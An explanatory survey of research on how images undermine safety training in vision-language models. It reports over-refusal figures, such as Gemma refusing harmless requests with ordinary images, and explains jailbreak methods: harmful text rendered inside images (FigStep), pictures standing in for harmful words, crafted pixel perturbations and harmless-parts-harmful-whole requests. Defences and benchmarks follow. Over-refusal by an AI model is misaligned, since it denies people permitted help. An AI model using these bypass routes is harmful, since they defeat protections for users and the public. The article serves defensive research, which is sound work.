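# Harmful answers triggered by images in multimodal models, and safety training without safety labels

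## What is a vision-language model, and where does its safety training come from?

A vision-language model (VLM), also called a multimodal large language model, is an AI model that takes images and text as input and answers in text. People use these models to read receipts, explain charts, check photographed homework and operate software from screenshots. Developers train most chat models to refuse certain requests, such as those for help with a crime. Since about 2023, researchers have found that this training often works less well when the request includes an image.

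Suppose a user asks a model how to sell illegal drugs, and the model declines. The user then attaches a picture of a drug deal and asks how to carry out "the behavior shown in the image". The request means the same thing, but part of it is now in the picture, and many models answer. Wang, Guan and colleagues (2025) give this substitution as an example of a known attack in *Do We Really Need Curated Malicious Data for Safety Alignment*. They also tested LLaVA-v1.5-7B, a small open vision-language model often used in academic research. It complied with 96% of the requests in one collection of image-based attacks, but refused about three quarters of the harmful questions in a separate text-only test. The two tests contain different questions, so this large gap isn't an exact measure of the picture's effect.

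### From pixels to an answer

Most VLMs have three parts. An image encoder turns a picture into lists of numbers (vectors) that describe what is in it. A small network called the connector converts these vectors into a form that a language model can use. The language model, usually an existing chat model, then writes the answer.

A language model represents each token, which is a word or piece of a word, as a vector of fixed length. The connector produces vectors of the same length from the image, so the language model can process the image and the question as one sequence.

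Google DeepMind's *Gemma 4 Technical Report* (2026) gives the sizes that a family of open-weight models uses to process images. For example, suppose a photograph is 1,200 pixels wide and 900 high, and the user has set a limit of 280 image tokens (the settings run from 70 to 1,120). The software shrinks the picture to fit the limit and rounds each side down to a multiple of 48 pixels, which gives 912 by 672. The encoder cuts this into 2,394 squares of 16 by 16 pixels and computes a vector for each. It then pools every block of three by three squares into one vector, which leaves 266. The language model takes these vectors together with the tokens of the user's question and produces its answer one token at a time, predicting each token from the image, the question and the answer so far.

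Qwen3-VL instead does the pooling in its connector, a two-layer network that compresses each two-by-two block of image features into a single token (Qwen Team, *Qwen3-VL Technical Report*, 2025). The 12-billion-parameter version of Gemma 4 is an exception to the three-part design because it has no image encoder. It uses a single matrix multiplication with 35 million parameters in place of an encoder with 550 million.

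The language model writes the answer, so any refusal must also come from it. But the connector's vectors are not word vectors, and a language model that learned to refuse from text alone was never trained on harmful requests accompanied by anything like them.

### What the model learns, and in what order

The language model in a vision-language model usually learns to refuse harmful requests before anyone attaches an image encoder. Its developers train it on text, then teach it to follow instructions and refuse harmful ones, using example refusals and people's judgements about which of two answers is better.

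The VLM's builders then join the parts and train again, typically in two steps. They first train only the connector, using captioned pictures. They then train the connector and the language model together on a large set of questions and answers about images, a step called visual instruction tuning. For LLaVA-v1.5, this second set has about 665,000 examples. According to Wang and colleagues, safety data are "hardly included" in this step, especially for models from academic groups. Nearly every example shows the model doing what the user asked, which can leave it with a compliance bias, a habit of answering any request that comes with an image.

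Liu, Nie and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Alignment for Vision Language Models*, had already described how a model with a safety-trained language part could still produce explicit descriptions of pornographic pictures. The language part may also have little safe behavior to pass on. *Text2VLM* (2025) compared LLaVA and VILA models on harmful prompts in text and in multimodal form. The models refused less often when the prompts were multimodal, most clearly for medical requests. On the other data sets, they were poor at refusing even in plain text.

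Larger developers have started to include images in safety training, though their reports differ a lot in how much they disclose. The clearest account is Microsoft's *Phi-4-reasoning-vision-15B Technical Report* (Aneja, Harrison and colleagues, 2026), which describes three stages: 2 million examples to train the connector, 62.8 million for visual instruction tuning, and a last 3.2 million that mix long documents and multi-image tasks with safety data. The safety data include VLGuard, a set of harmful and harmless requests with pictures, and Hateful Memes, a set for recognising hate in captioned images. The finished model still broke the content policy in 1.4% of automated tests with text input and 4.5% with image input. The two tests may not be equally hard, so I read this only as a sign that the gap has narrowed and has probably not closed.

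Google DeepMind reports that it filtered unsafe outputs from the training examples and applied "train-time mitigations", but doesn't say what these were or whether they involved pictures. It tested image input with all external safety filters switched off and found few policy violations. Qwen Team describes a filter that removes question-and-answer pairs with the potential to generate harmful content, and later rewards for helpfulness, accuracy and following instructions, but no stage that teaches refusal. Because the filter removes bad examples without supplying any refusals, whatever caution Qwen3-VL has may come largely from its language model.

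The Gemma models allow a rough comparison of safety before and after vision was added. *Non-Monotonic Safety Alignment Across Gemma Generations* (2026) used an automated search for prompts that get past a model's safety training. The search succeeded about 19% of the time against Gemma 2, 33.7% against Gemma 3, the first generation that could read images, and 12.3% against Gemma 4. The paper suggests that adding vision may have disturbed Gemma 3's safety training, but this is a guess, since outsiders can't see what else changed. Vision doesn't have to make a model less safe, since Gemma 4 also reads images and had the lowest rate of the three.

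Safety training can also fail to carry over to a new form of answer. In *Visual Grounding Safety in Vision-Language Models*, Shayegani, Krishna and colleagues (2026) wrote 15,401 pairs of harmful requests. The two requests in each pair differed only in whether they asked the model to reply in words or to mark a place in the picture with a point or a box. Across five VLMs, the refusal rate was 31 to 59 percentage points lower for the marking version, depending on the subject of the request.

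### Fine-tuning and LoRA

Most remedies researchers propose are forms of fine-tuning, or training a finished model further on a smaller set of examples chosen for some purpose. Full fine-tuning adjusts every weight in the model and needs a lot of memory.

LoRA (low-rank adaptation) is an alternative that trains far fewer numbers. It freezes the original weights and pairs a d × k weight matrix W with two thin matrices, B (d × r) and A (r × k), where r is small. The model then computes with W + BA, usually with BA multiplied by a constant, and training changes only A and B. If W is 4,096 × 4,096 and r is 16, LoRA trains 131,072 numbers instead of 16.8 million, or less than 1%.

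This lets a university laboratory run safety experiments. *When Helpers Become Hazards* (2026), a benchmark paper on dangers in daily life, reports using LoRA to fine-tune three VLMs of 7 to 11 billion parameters on existing safety data with a single A100 graphics processor.

### Counting harmful answers

The usual measure is the attack success rate (ASR), the share of harmful test requests that the model complied with, according to some judge. If a model gives harmful answers to 178 of 500 harmful requests, its ASR is 35.6%. A lower ASR means a safer model. With 500 requests, the sampling error is about four percentage points either way, so a small difference between two models may be due to chance.

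A model can get a low ASR by refusing everything. A program that answers every request with "I can't help with that" gives 0 harmful answers to the 500 requests, so its ASR is 0%, but it also refuses harmless requests such as reading a receipt. Researchers therefore also need to measure over-refusal, the share of harmless requests that a model refuses, which is 100% for this program. Oaphy, Xiang and colleagues (2026) similarly point out in *COMIC* that a safety filter that blocks everything lowers attack success but is unusable.

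Real models can get close to this. When Wang and colleagues fine-tuned four LLaVA models on VLGuard alone, with no ordinary examples mixed in, each model refused at least 99% of the harmful questions in a text test. But the models answered only 43% to 62% of the harmless ones, compared with 90% or more before the fine-tuning.

Pictures can raise over-refusal as well as lower refusal. *Do VLMs Share Safety Neurons Across Modalities?* (2026) measured both for several kinds of image, and two of its models behaved quite differently:

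| Share of requests refused | Gemma-4-31B | GLM-4.1V-9B-Thinking |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Harmful, text only | 94.5% | 79.2% |
| Harmful, with a harmful image | 99.5% | 67.8% |
| Harmless, text only | 1.8% | 0.9% |
| Harmless, with an ordinary safe image | 19.2% | 2.2% |
| Harmless, with the text rendered as an image | 32.1% | 11.7% |

Gemma refused almost one in five harmless requests when an ordinary safe image was attached. This is hard to reconcile with Google DeepMind's statement that unjustified refusals stay low, although the company used its own tests. Judging Gemma only on harmful requests would miss this problem, because there it looks nearly perfect, and even safer with an image. Harmfulness ratings need the same caution. In *Alignment Drift in Multimodal LLMs* (2026), Claude models scored low on harmfulness partly because they refused more often than the others.

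### Who decides that an answer is harmful?

Both rates depend on a judge, and researchers use three kinds. The simplest is a program that looks for stock phrases such as "I'm sorry" or "I cannot" and counts every answer without one as compliance. It takes little compute and gives the same result every time. The second is a general-purpose language model with written instructions on how to score an answer. The third is a specialised safety classifier such as Llama Guard, which is trained to sort requests and answers into safe and unsafe under a fixed list of harms.

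These scoring methods can disagree about a single answer. Suppose a reply opens with "I'm sorry, I can't help with that" and then explains, in general terms, how people forge identity cards. The phrase-matching program records a refusal. A safety classifier that processes the whole reply may well mark it unsafe, and a general model may label it partial compliance, which may or may not count towards the ASR, depending on the researchers' threshold. If a model instead misinterprets the attack and replies that the picture shows a man at a table, the program records a successful attack because the reply contains no apology, even though it contains nothing harmful.

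Wang and colleagues tried a version of Llama Guard but used phrase matching for their published figures. Llama Guard gave lower attack success rates because it did not treat some of the sensitive topics as harmful, even when the tested model had failed to refuse. General models have biases too. Liu and colleagues warned that scores from GPT-4 alone can differ from what people prefer, and added human assessments.

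Some judges rate how harmful an answer is instead of giving a yes-or-no verdict. For *Phi-4-Mini Technical Report* (2025), Microsoft used a fine-tuned version of GPT-4o to give each answer a severity score for harms such as violence and self-harm. These scores keep more information than a yes-or-no verdict, but someone still has to choose a cut-off to turn them into an attack success rate (ASR).

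The choice of judge can change a result more than many safety methods do. If 50 of the 178 harmful answers in the earlier example were vague or off the point, a stricter judge would count 128, and the ASR would drop from 35.6% to 25.6% with no change to the model. A sensible precaution is to have people label a sample of the answers and check how often the automatic judge agrees with their labels, as *Which Image Property Carries the Jailbreak?* (2026) did.

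## How can an image lead a safety-trained model to a harmful answer?

Researchers have found several ways an image can lead a model to answer a request it would otherwise refuse. The image can contain the harmful words as text, show the thing the request is about, or hide small computed changes in its pixels. It can also be harmless by itself and become dangerous only when combined with the user's question. These differences affect the remedy, because a model that can't connect an image to a question needs different training from one that makes the connection and answers anyway.

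### Harmful words inside the picture

FigStep, a test set from 2023, puts the harmful request in an image as text and pairs it with a typed message that contains only an ordinary instruction about that text. A filter that checks typed text therefore finds nothing harmful. The model can read the request in the image, since it carries it out, but it doesn't refuse as it would if the user had typed the same words.

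Oaphy and colleagues ran 500 FigStep requests on four open models with no defence in place. LLaVA-1.5 gave harmful answers to 58.58% of them, Qwen-VL to 24.01%, LLaVA-1.6 to 14.68% and MiniGPT-4 to 11.95%. All four models are more than two years old, so these rates are mainly of historical interest.

A model's attack success rate can also be low because it reads text in images poorly, since it can't carry out a request it can't read. Improving its reading may therefore make it easier to attack unless its refusals improve too. Gemma-4-31B often refuses harmless text in images, which suggests that developers can also overcorrect.

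### A picture of the subject

*MM-SafetyBench* (2023) tests models with pictures that show the subject of a harmful request. According to *Steering Multimodal Large Language Models Decoding for Context-Aware Safety* (2025), the benchmark has 5,040 image-text pairs in 13 scenarios and found failures in most of the 12 models tested. In some versions the typed text states the harmful request outright, while in others it replaces the revealing words with harmless ones, so the model has to get the subject from the picture.

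The benchmark grew out of a comparison on LLaVA-1.5. For each harmful question, the researchers found a related picture through Google Images and drew an unrelated one at random from a set of LLaVA training images. The model refused or gave a warning when shown the unrelated picture, but the attack success rate rose sharply with the related one. The question was the same both times, so the model had the information it needed to refuse. The related picture's content caused the failure, since the presence of an image alone had not been enough.

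Some pairs in MM-SafetyBench don't work as tests. Shi, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *MME-Safety*, checked the benchmark by hand while building their own and kept only 430 pairs. They dropped those that didn't convey the dangerous meaning, such as one with a picture that was meant to suggest tax evasion but didn't. A harmless answer to such a pair is little evidence of safety, because the model may never have received a harmful request.

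HADES, from 2024, is smaller, with about 700 items in five categories of harm. Its pictures are more elaborate. The researchers moved the harmful content from the text into the image, then crafted the image to make that content stronger. The typed words alone give a model little reason to refuse, so it has to judge the picture itself.

### Changes that people don't notice

An attacker can also calculate small adjustments to an image's pixels that change the encoder's vectors but leave the picture looking like an ordinary photograph. Oaphy and colleagues note in their survey of earlier attacks that such adjustments can produce unsafe answers without changing the model's weights. Training the model to recognise dangerous scenes may not help, because the vectors no longer match what a person would see.

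Only deliberate attackers send such images, so the problem is how to defend against attack. The ordinary photographs in the next group of tests pose a separate problem.

### Harmless parts, harmful whole

Suppose a user attaches a photograph of a field crossed by power lines and asks for tips on flying a kite there. The photograph and the question are each harmless, but a list of tips that ignores the power lines could get someone killed. A good answer would start by warning the user about the lines.

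*Safe Inputs but Unsafe Output* (2024) introduced SIUO, a benchmark for this problem. It covers nine areas, including self-harm, privacy and religion, with subjects such as kites near power lines. People wrote 167 of the cases. Another 102 came from a set of 2,000 images, about one case for every twenty images, using questions that GPT-4o proposed and people edited. To check that the inputs were harmless, the team ran the cases through two commercial content filters. The filter on Microsoft's GPT-4V service passed 94.76% of them, and Gemini's passed 95.96%.

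According to the SIUO paper, a model needs three abilities to answer such a case well. It has to combine the picture with the text (integration), draw on the relevant facts (knowledge) and predict what will happen if the user follows its advice (reasoning). In the kite example, it must link the lines in the photograph to the kite, recall that a kite string can carry current, and infer that the user is about to stand underneath. Models that were poor at integration also did badly on the other two.

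In the 2024 results, human judges rated only about 53% of GPT-4V's answers safe on the 167 human-written cases, the best score among 15 models. The median of the others was 23.65%. Larger models generally did better, although the difference between 7 and 13 billion parameters was small. The judges also recorded whether each answer was useful, and GPT-4V often refused without offering helpful advice.

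FigStep measures a model's failure to apply a refusal it has learned. SIUO's kite example is different because neither the words nor the picture resembles anything the model has learned to refuse, so the failure is partly a lack of understanding. A more capable model might do better on such examples without new safety training, as the results for larger models also suggest.

Two other benchmarks work on the same principle. Multimodal Situational Safety has about 1,900 items in four categories and places requests in physical surroundings. It includes pairs with the same question but different pictures, where whether it is safe to answer depends on the picture. VLSU covers 15 categories of harm and has a separate set of harmless requests with sensitive pictures for measuring over-refusal.

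### Which object does the user mean?

A request can be safe for one part of an image and harmful for another. For example, a user might send a screenshot of a long, ordinary document with one dangerous passage highlighted and ask for a summary of the highlighted part. A filter that evaluates the request and image as a whole may let them through, because the request is routine and nearly everything in the image is harmless. The harm appears only when the model identifies which passage the user means.

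In August 2026, Oaphy and colleagues argued that safety checks should therefore judge an action together with its target. Their filter, COMIC, runs before the model answers. It works out from the text what the user wants done, and lists the passages and objects in the picture that the user might mean. It keeps the five likeliest candidates, estimates the risk of carrying out the request on each, and uses the highest:

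p(unsafe) = max over i of pᵢ(unsafe)

Suppose the five risks are 0.05, 0.10, 0.02, 0.70 and 0.04. The filter uses the highest, 0.70, because the user may well mean the fourth candidate. The average, 0.18, would make the request look fairly safe. The filter also blocks the request if the text in the image is hard to read or the candidates are hard to tell apart. As a result, it will block some harmless requests.

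With COMIC in place, the reported attack success rate on FigStep fell to about 0.1% for all four models. Since 0.08% of 500 requests is less than half an answer, the figures must be averages over several runs or contain an error. A larger problem is that the team didn't build a benchmark for the failure it describes. It used FigStep and 150 items from JailBreakV-28K, a large and varied collection of attacks. A FigStep image contains little besides the harmful writing, so it hardly tests whether a model picks the right object among many. The document example convincingly describes a risk, but these experiments don't show how often models fail in that way.

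### When the text gives the harm away

High scores on many image benchmarks are hard to interpret because the typed text repeats the dangerous content of the picture, so a model can refuse without using the picture. *VLSBench* (Hu, Liu and colleagues, 2024) calls this flaw visual safety information leakage, or visual leakage. For example, if someone sends a photograph of a forged identity card and asks how to forge an identity card, the model can refuse based on the question alone.

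They defined the flaw with a safety classifier as the judge, J. Let T be the text and I the image. For a pair that the judge labels unsafe, there is leakage if

J(T, I) = J(T)

that is, if the judge reaches the same verdict from the text alone.

The team applied this test to four collections. In VLSafe, the judge marked 91.35% of the pairs unsafe, and 91.08% were unsafe both as a pair and as text alone. Only about three in every 1,000 pairs were therefore unsafe only with the picture. The two percentages also differed by less than one point in each of the other three collections, which included JailBreakV and FigStep's set of questions.

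This isn't conclusive, because the judge was a vision-language model. If it tends to neglect images, removing the image will hardly change its verdict, whatever the benchmark contains. It also rated only 31% of the pairs in one collection unsafe before the images were removed.

Hu and colleagues fine-tuned LLaVA-v1.5-7B on text-only safety examples. Its share of safe answers rose from 25.32% to 99.64% on VLSafe, and from 50.61% to 96.40% on FigStep's questions. The best method that did use images scored only 0.2 or 0.3 points higher. A model can therefore get nearly full marks on these tests without any safety training on images.

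The SIUO paper had classed FigStep, MM-SafetyBench and HADES as tests with harmless text, which seems to contradict the finding about FigStep. Both can be right, because several of these tests contain a plain and a disguised wording of the same request. A score is therefore hard to interpret without knowing which wording the researchers used.

VLSBench is an attempt to build a test without the flaw. It has 2,241 pairs in six categories, and the team made them in four steps:

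1. A model wrote harmful questions, either to go with a description of a dangerous scene or about an existing photograph.
2. GPT-4o rewrote each question so that it no longer revealed what the picture showed.
3. Where there was only a description, an image generator drew the scene, and another model checked the result and asked for a new version if it didn't match.
4. GPT-4o and then the researchers removed pairs that didn't fit together or were harmless after all.

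The models of the time did badly. GPT-4o, acting as judge, counted an answer as safe if it refused or included a warning. LLaVA-v1.5-7B gave safe answers in 6.60% of cases, GPT-4o itself in 21.43% and Gemini 1.5 Pro in 49.78%. Most of the safe answers were warnings.

Training without images also helped much less here, at least for LLaVA. It raised the 7-billion-parameter model to only 13.99%, while methods that used images reached between 21.26% and 35.47%. But training on text alone raised Qwen2-VL-7B from 13.77% to 67.42%, not very far behind the 78.39% it reached with images. Perhaps the model applied what it had learned from text to images. It may also just have become more cautious about everything, which VLSBench can't detect because every pair in it calls for caution.

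Adding a safety instruction had a similar effect. In a test on 500 pairs, it raised LLaVA-v1.5-7B's score from 6.6% to 44.5% without any training. Some of the earlier failures may therefore have happened because the model didn't check for danger, although here too the gain may reflect general caution.

### How recent models score

Wu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *ContraSafe-VL*, present a training set, but they also tested three open models as their developers had released them. They used one judge throughout, the safety classifier SingGuard-8B, and averaged over three runs. These are the results for six of their eight test sets:

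| Share of answers judged harmless | Qwen2-VL-7B | InternVL3.5-8B | Qwen3-VL-8B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MM-SafetyBench | 72.18% | 86.63% | 96.99% |
| HADES | 33.20% | 79.87% | 96.53% |
| VLSBench | 80.05% | 81.93% | 95.27% |
| VLSU | 77.78% | 86.12% | 94.41% |
| SIUO | 91.16% | 90.36% | 98.19% |
| JailBreakV | 72.50% | 72.50% | 60.00% |

The clearest progress is on HADES, where Qwen2-VL gave a harmless answer a third of the time and Qwen3-VL almost always did, according to the same judge. A small open model can now do well on pictures that openly show something dangerous without extra safety training.

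Much of the rise in the SIUO row, from 53% in 2024 to 98% in 2026, probably comes from the scoring rather than the models, because Qwen2-VL-7B is also from 2024 and scores 91% here. Scoring can have a large effect on VLSBench too, where Qwen2-VL-7B got 13.77% from Hu and colleagues and 80.05% from Wu and colleagues. Hu and colleagues wanted a refusal or a warning, while Wu and colleagues accepted any answer that their judge found harmless. If a model tells the kite flyer to stand with their back to the wind and never mentions the power lines, the answer fails by the first standard and may pass by the second.

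JailBreakV is an odd exception, because the newest Qwen model does worse on it than the older two. Part of this benchmark uses wording designed to get past a model's refusals. Hu and colleagues also found that the text in this benchmark reveals the harm. Qwen3-VL's 40% failure rate therefore probably comes more from the disguised wording than from the images, and training on images may not fix it. Wu and colleagues didn't test the effects of wording and images separately.

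Shayegani and colleagues tested five models, including commercial ones, on 659 VLSU items in which the picture is harmless by itself but the full request is harmful. When the request asked for an answer in words, Claude Sonnet 4.6 refused 93.6% and Qwen3-VL-8B refused 78.0%. The other three models, including Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash, refused fewer than 60%. Counting only refusals is stricter than counting every harmless answer, which may be why Qwen3-VL looks worse here than in the table. The test may also be easier than it sounds, because the researchers rewrote the questions, and a model can refuse one of the printed examples from the text alone. That example asks where in a room someone could take drugs without staff noticing.

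Shi and colleagues tested 17 models on 3,801 pairs of images and text. The pairs vary how openly the image and the text each reveal the harm, with three levels for each and roughly equal numbers of pairs in all nine combinations. The share of harmful answers ranged from 11.31% for the largest Qwen3-VL to 55.62% for DeepSeek-VL2, with Claude Sonnet 4 at 11.87% and Gemini 3 Pro at 34.42%. A version of Qwen3-VL-8B that reasons before answering gave harmful answers in 19.83% of cases, a much higher rate than the ordinary version had on the older benchmarks in the table, except JailBreakV.

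Reasoning before answering didn't make the models safer. The share of harmful answers rose from 14.68% to 43.70% for an 11-billion-parameter Llama model and from 11.31% to 15.34% for the largest Qwen3-VL. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet it rose from 12.80% to 13.96%, which could be chance. Shi and colleagues suggest that a model working through a problem puts finishing the task ahead of its safety rules, but they didn't test this explanation.

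They also recorded whether each answer addressed the request. When the text was harmless and the picture openly showed the danger, 93% of answers did, compared with 50.8% when the picture was neutral too, as in SIUO. A low rate of harmful answers to these subtlest requests therefore doesn't show that models noticed the danger, because about half of the answers didn't address the request.

Models gave harmful answers more often to requests with minor consequences (30.59%) than to those with moderate (23.16%) or severe consequences (23.73%). The rate was highest for requests that could cause financial damage, at 36.81%.

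## Why does safety learned from text weaken when an image is present?

Each layer of a language model computes a vector, called an activation, for every token in a request. Researchers usually study the activation at the last token of the input, because it draws on the whole request and the model uses it to choose the first word of its answer. In a safety-trained language model, harmful and harmless requests produce clearly different activations there, and refusal seems to depend on this difference.

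Adding an image to a request changes the model's activations, a change researchers call a representation shift. The usual explanation for lost refusals is that this shift moves the activations away from the region where the model learned to recognise harm. Image vectors and word vectors tend to form separate clusters, a separation called the modality gap, because the image encoder and the language model learn mostly separately. The gap tends to remain even after the connector gives both kinds of vector the same number of dimensions.

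*VLM-Guard* (2025) attributes the weakening of safety to the modality gap. LLaVA gave harmful answers to 15 of 100 harmful requests in text alone, and to 34 when the same requests came with a blank image, which doesn't change what the user is asking for. In a plot of the activations, harmful and harmless requests were largely separate without the image but overlapped much more when the image was added.

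### Subtracting the shift

If the shift causes the failure, undoing it should bring refusals back. Liu, Shang and colleagues (2025) tried this in *Unraveling and Mitigating Safety Alignment Degradation of Vision-Language Models*, using a method called Cross-Modality Representation Manipulation (CMRM). They first gave three models the 1,110 harmful requests in VLSafe in several forms. The typed text of these requests already reveals the harm, so the models have enough information to refuse in every form.

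| Share of unsafe answers on VLSafe | LLaVA-v1.5-7B | LLaVA-v1.5-13B | ShareGPT4V |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Text only | 1.91% | 0.68% | 4.13% |
| Text with a written caption of the image | 5.52% | 1.25% | 5.32% |
| Text with a blank image | 56.87% | 38.51% | 52.36% |
| Text with the image under heavy noise | 57.21% | 32.88% | 55.29% |
| Text with the original image | 61.53% | 31.80% | 57.09% |
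| Original image, after CMRM | 3.15% | 0.79% | 1.46% |

The text-only row comes from the finished vision-language models, tested without the image, so visual instruction tuning had not erased their ability to refuse.

CMRM corrects the activations in four steps:

1. Run the request without an image and record the last token's activation at each layer, h_text.
2. Run it with a blank image and record h_blank. The difference, h_blank − h_text, estimates what the mere presence of an image does.
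3. Run it with the real image to get h_image, and subtract the estimated effect:

   h_corrected = h_image − α(h_blank − h_text)

4. Let the model write its answer from the corrected activations.

The number α sets how much of the shift to remove. Suppose each activation had only two numbers, with h_text = (2, 1), h_blank = (5, 1) and h_image = (6, 3). The blank image causes a shift of (3, 0), so subtracting it with α = 1 gives a corrected activation of (3, 3). The remaining difference from the text-only activation, (1, 2), is what this particular picture added. One of the paper's printed formulas has the opposite sign and would push the activation further from the text-only one, but the paper's derivation and stated aim match the subtraction used here.

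The 3.15% in the table comes from measuring the shift separately for each request. A version that needs less computation uses one common direction extracted from many requests, and it left 5.41% of LLaVA-v1.5-7B's answers unsafe. Neither version involves training. An α of about 1 worked best, since larger values made answers less useful. The correction had to cover nearly all 32 layers. In a test of the common-direction version, correcting only layers 5 to 24 left 16.94% of answers unsafe, compared with 4.32% when all layers were corrected. The per-request version slightly lowered the model's score on science questions, from 68.03 to 66.14.

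*Understanding and Defending VLM Jailbreaks via Jailbreak-Related Representation Shift* (Wei, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports much weaker results for CMRM. On LLaVA-1.5-7B, with HADES pictures that combined a scene with harmful keywords, the per-request version lowered the attack success rate only from 84.9% to 74.5%, and the science score dropped from 64.0 to 45.2. On ShareGPT4V, CMRM reduced attack success far more but again substantially reduced general ability. The two teams used different tests and judges, and Wei and colleagues were comparing CMRM with their own method, but the 3.15% result still may not carry over to other kinds of attack.

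### Does the model still recognise the harm?

CMRM removes the whole effect of a blank image but does not show which part of that effect weakens refusal. The image may keep the model from detecting the harm, or the model may still detect it and answer anyway.

Zou, Kang and colleagues (2025) argue in *Understanding and Rectifying Safety Perception Distortion in VLMs* that an image makes it harder for the model to recognize a harmful request. They trained linear probes, which are simple classifiers, to tell safe requests from unsafe ones using the model's activations. For LLaVA-1.5-7B and MiniGPT-4-7B, the probes were about 90% accurate when a written caption replaced the image, but only about 65% accurate with the image itself, where guessing would give 50%. A probe trained on the text versions classified about 70% of the unsafe image requests as safe.

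Their correction, ShiftDC, removes only the part of the shift that makes a request look safer. They compute a safety direction, s, by subtracting the average activation of unsafe text requests from that of safe ones. For each new request, they have a model write a caption for the picture and measure the shift, m, from the caption version to the image version. They then subtract the part of m that lies along s:

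h_corrected = h_image − ((m · s) / ‖s‖²) s

If s is (1, 0) and m is (3, 4), ShiftDC subtracts (3, 0) and keeps (0, 4), which should hold most of what the picture shows. ShiftDC reduced the success rate of FigStep attacks on LLaVA-1.5-7B from 62.4% to 8.5% and hardly changed the model's score on a general test of visual ability.

Wei and colleagues object to the data behind this explanation. In the tests they criticise, a picture replaces the harmful words in the request, so a failure could come from the new wording rather than the image. Some harms, such as fraud, are also hard to show in a picture. The objection is fair, since Shi and colleagues discarded most of MM-SafetyBench partly because of such pictures. Zou and colleagues' captions may add to the problem, because the model that wrote them was given the user's request and could state a danger that the picture only hinted at.

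Wei and colleagues used requests whose typed words were openly harmful. They compared the activations for harmless requests, harmful requests that the model refused, and harmful requests that it answered. The answered requests formed their own group, and probes separated all three groups almost perfectly in the middle and later layers. If the image had hidden the harm, the answered requests should have looked like the harmless ones. Many of the harmful answers also contained warnings. In one example, LLaVA gave steps for hacking a device and ended by noting that hacking is illegal. The researchers conclude that the model recognises harm but fails to refuse.

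This evidence also has weaknesses. The probes could have relied on differences in style or in the kind of picture, because the harmless requests came from LLaVA's own instruction data and the harmful ones from two attack benchmarks. The team also identified warnings by searching for phrases such as "always ensure that" and "it's crucial to", which appear in ordinary instructions too, so the search may have counted some answers that contained no safety warning.

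The two accounts may describe different failures. A model can miss harm that appears only in the picture, but it is less likely to miss harm that the user has typed. A result from Wei and colleagues' correction, JRS-Rem (Jailbreak-Related Shift Removal), fits this reading for one model. JRS-Rem computes a direction, d, from the average activation of refused harmful requests to that of answered ones. It then measures how the image shifts the activation of a new request and, if the cosine similarity between that shift and d is above 0.2, subtracts the part of the shift that lies along d. Wei and colleagues found that this similarity was usually above 0.3 for harmful requests the model answered and below 0.1 for harmless requests.

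On HADES requests with openly harmful text, JRS-Rem cut LLaVA-1.5-7B's attack success rate from 84.9% to 12.4%. When only the picture conveyed the harm, the rate fell from 67.0% to 35.3%. LLaVA may have failed to detect the harm in many of those pictures, in which case there was no suppressed refusal for JRS-Rem to restore. But on the same requests, JRS-Rem lowered the rate to 9.2% for ShareGPT4V and 3.6% for InternVL-Chat-19B, so this explanation doesn't seem to apply to every model.

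*VLM-Guard* also depends on the model still recognizing some harm when an image is present, although it describes the line between harmful and harmless requests as blurred. It derives a harm direction from pairs of harmful and harmless text questions, and strengthens an activation along that direction only if the activation already points that way. The method would therefore have little to strengthen if the image erased every sign of harm. With a blank image attached, it reduced LLaVA's harmful answers from 34 to 6 in 100.

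### Warnings that come late

Models sometimes begin a harmful answer and object to it afterwards. In *The Safety Reminder*, Tang, Xin and colleagues (2025) recorded where signs of refusal appeared in the answers of two open models. As they allowed longer answers, these signs increasingly clustered towards the end. The researchers call this delayed safety awareness and suggest two reasons. Once a model has started to comply, its own earlier words make it more likely to continue than to stop. The model also learned to recognise harm in text, and its answer gradually puts the image's content into text.

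The second reason would support the view that images hide harm, but it can't explain the hacking example, because the user's typed request mentioned hacking from the start. The model may also simply have learned to add a closing warning from instructions that end with a disclaimer, so the warning is weak evidence that it recognised the danger earlier.

Tang and colleagues base a defence on this delay. They train a soft prompt, a short series of vectors that the model processes like words. They place it after the beginning of a harmful answer and adjust it until the model goes on to refuse. They also train it on harmless answers so that the model continues those normally. In use, a small classifier checks the activations at regular intervals and inserts the soft prompt if the answer looks harmful. The language model's own weights stay the same, but the training needs examples marked harmful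 and harmless.

In an earlier paper, *CoCA*, Gao, Pi and colleagues (2024) gave LLaVA-7B a written instruction not to help with illegal activities. For requests about illegal activity written inside an image, the attack success rate fell from 52.5% to 36.0%. They took this as a sign that safety learned from text still applied to images, but more weakly, and looked for a way to amplify it.

CoCA does this each time the model chooses a token. The model gives every possible next token a score, called a logit, before turning the scores into probabilities. CoCA computes the scores with the safety sentence (L_with) and without it (L_without), and exaggerates the difference:

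L_final = L_with + α(L_with − L_without)

Suppose the only candidates are "Sorry" and "Sure". Without the sentence, "Sorry" scores 1 and "Sure" scores 3, so "Sorry" has a probability of about 12%. Adding the sentence changes the scores to 2 and 2.5, which raises that probability to 38%. With α = 4, the value the team used, the final scores are 6 and 0.5, and "Sorry" becomes almost certain.

CoCA brought the 52.5% down to 17.5%. It helped much less when the image also contained a generated scene, with a drop from 71.1% to 62.8%. The choice of sentence also mattered a great deal. A longer version that listed examples of illegal activities gave 54.6% with CoCA, slightly worse than no defence. CoCA is now mainly of historical interest, but it restored many refusals without measuring or correcting a representation shift.

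### Blank, harmless and harmful images

The explanations make different predictions about what happens when a user types a harmful request and attaches different images. The papers don't set these out side by side, but they follow roughly from each account:

| Image attached | Any image shifts the request (CMRM, *VLM-Guard*) | The image hides the harm (ShiftDC) | The model recognises harm but doesn't refuse (JRS-Rem) |
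| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Blank | Refusal weakens | The request looks safer, so refusal weakens | The request still looks harmful, but refusal weakens somewhat |
| Harmless and unrelated | About the same as blank | About the same as blank | About the same as blank |
| Shows the harmful subject | Only a little worse than blank | The model largely misses the added harm | The model registers the harm, but refusal weakens most |

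The VLSafe results suggest that images weaken safety largely regardless of what they show. A blank image weakened the safety of LLaVA-v1.5-7B nearly as much as the original image did, and it weakened the 13-billion-parameter model more than the original did. Zou and colleagues also found that blank images shifted activations towards the side associated with safe inputs.

The picture's content also matters, as the comparison of related and unrelated pictures behind MM-SafetyBench showed. Wei and colleagues tested this by covering HADES pictures with different amounts of noise. As more of the harmful scene became visible, both the movement along d and the attack success rate rose. In LLaVA, any image can weaken refusal, and a relevant harmful one can weaken it further. CMRM's blank image can estimate only the effect common to all images, which may be why CMRM did so much better on VLSafe's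 harmless pictures than on HADES.

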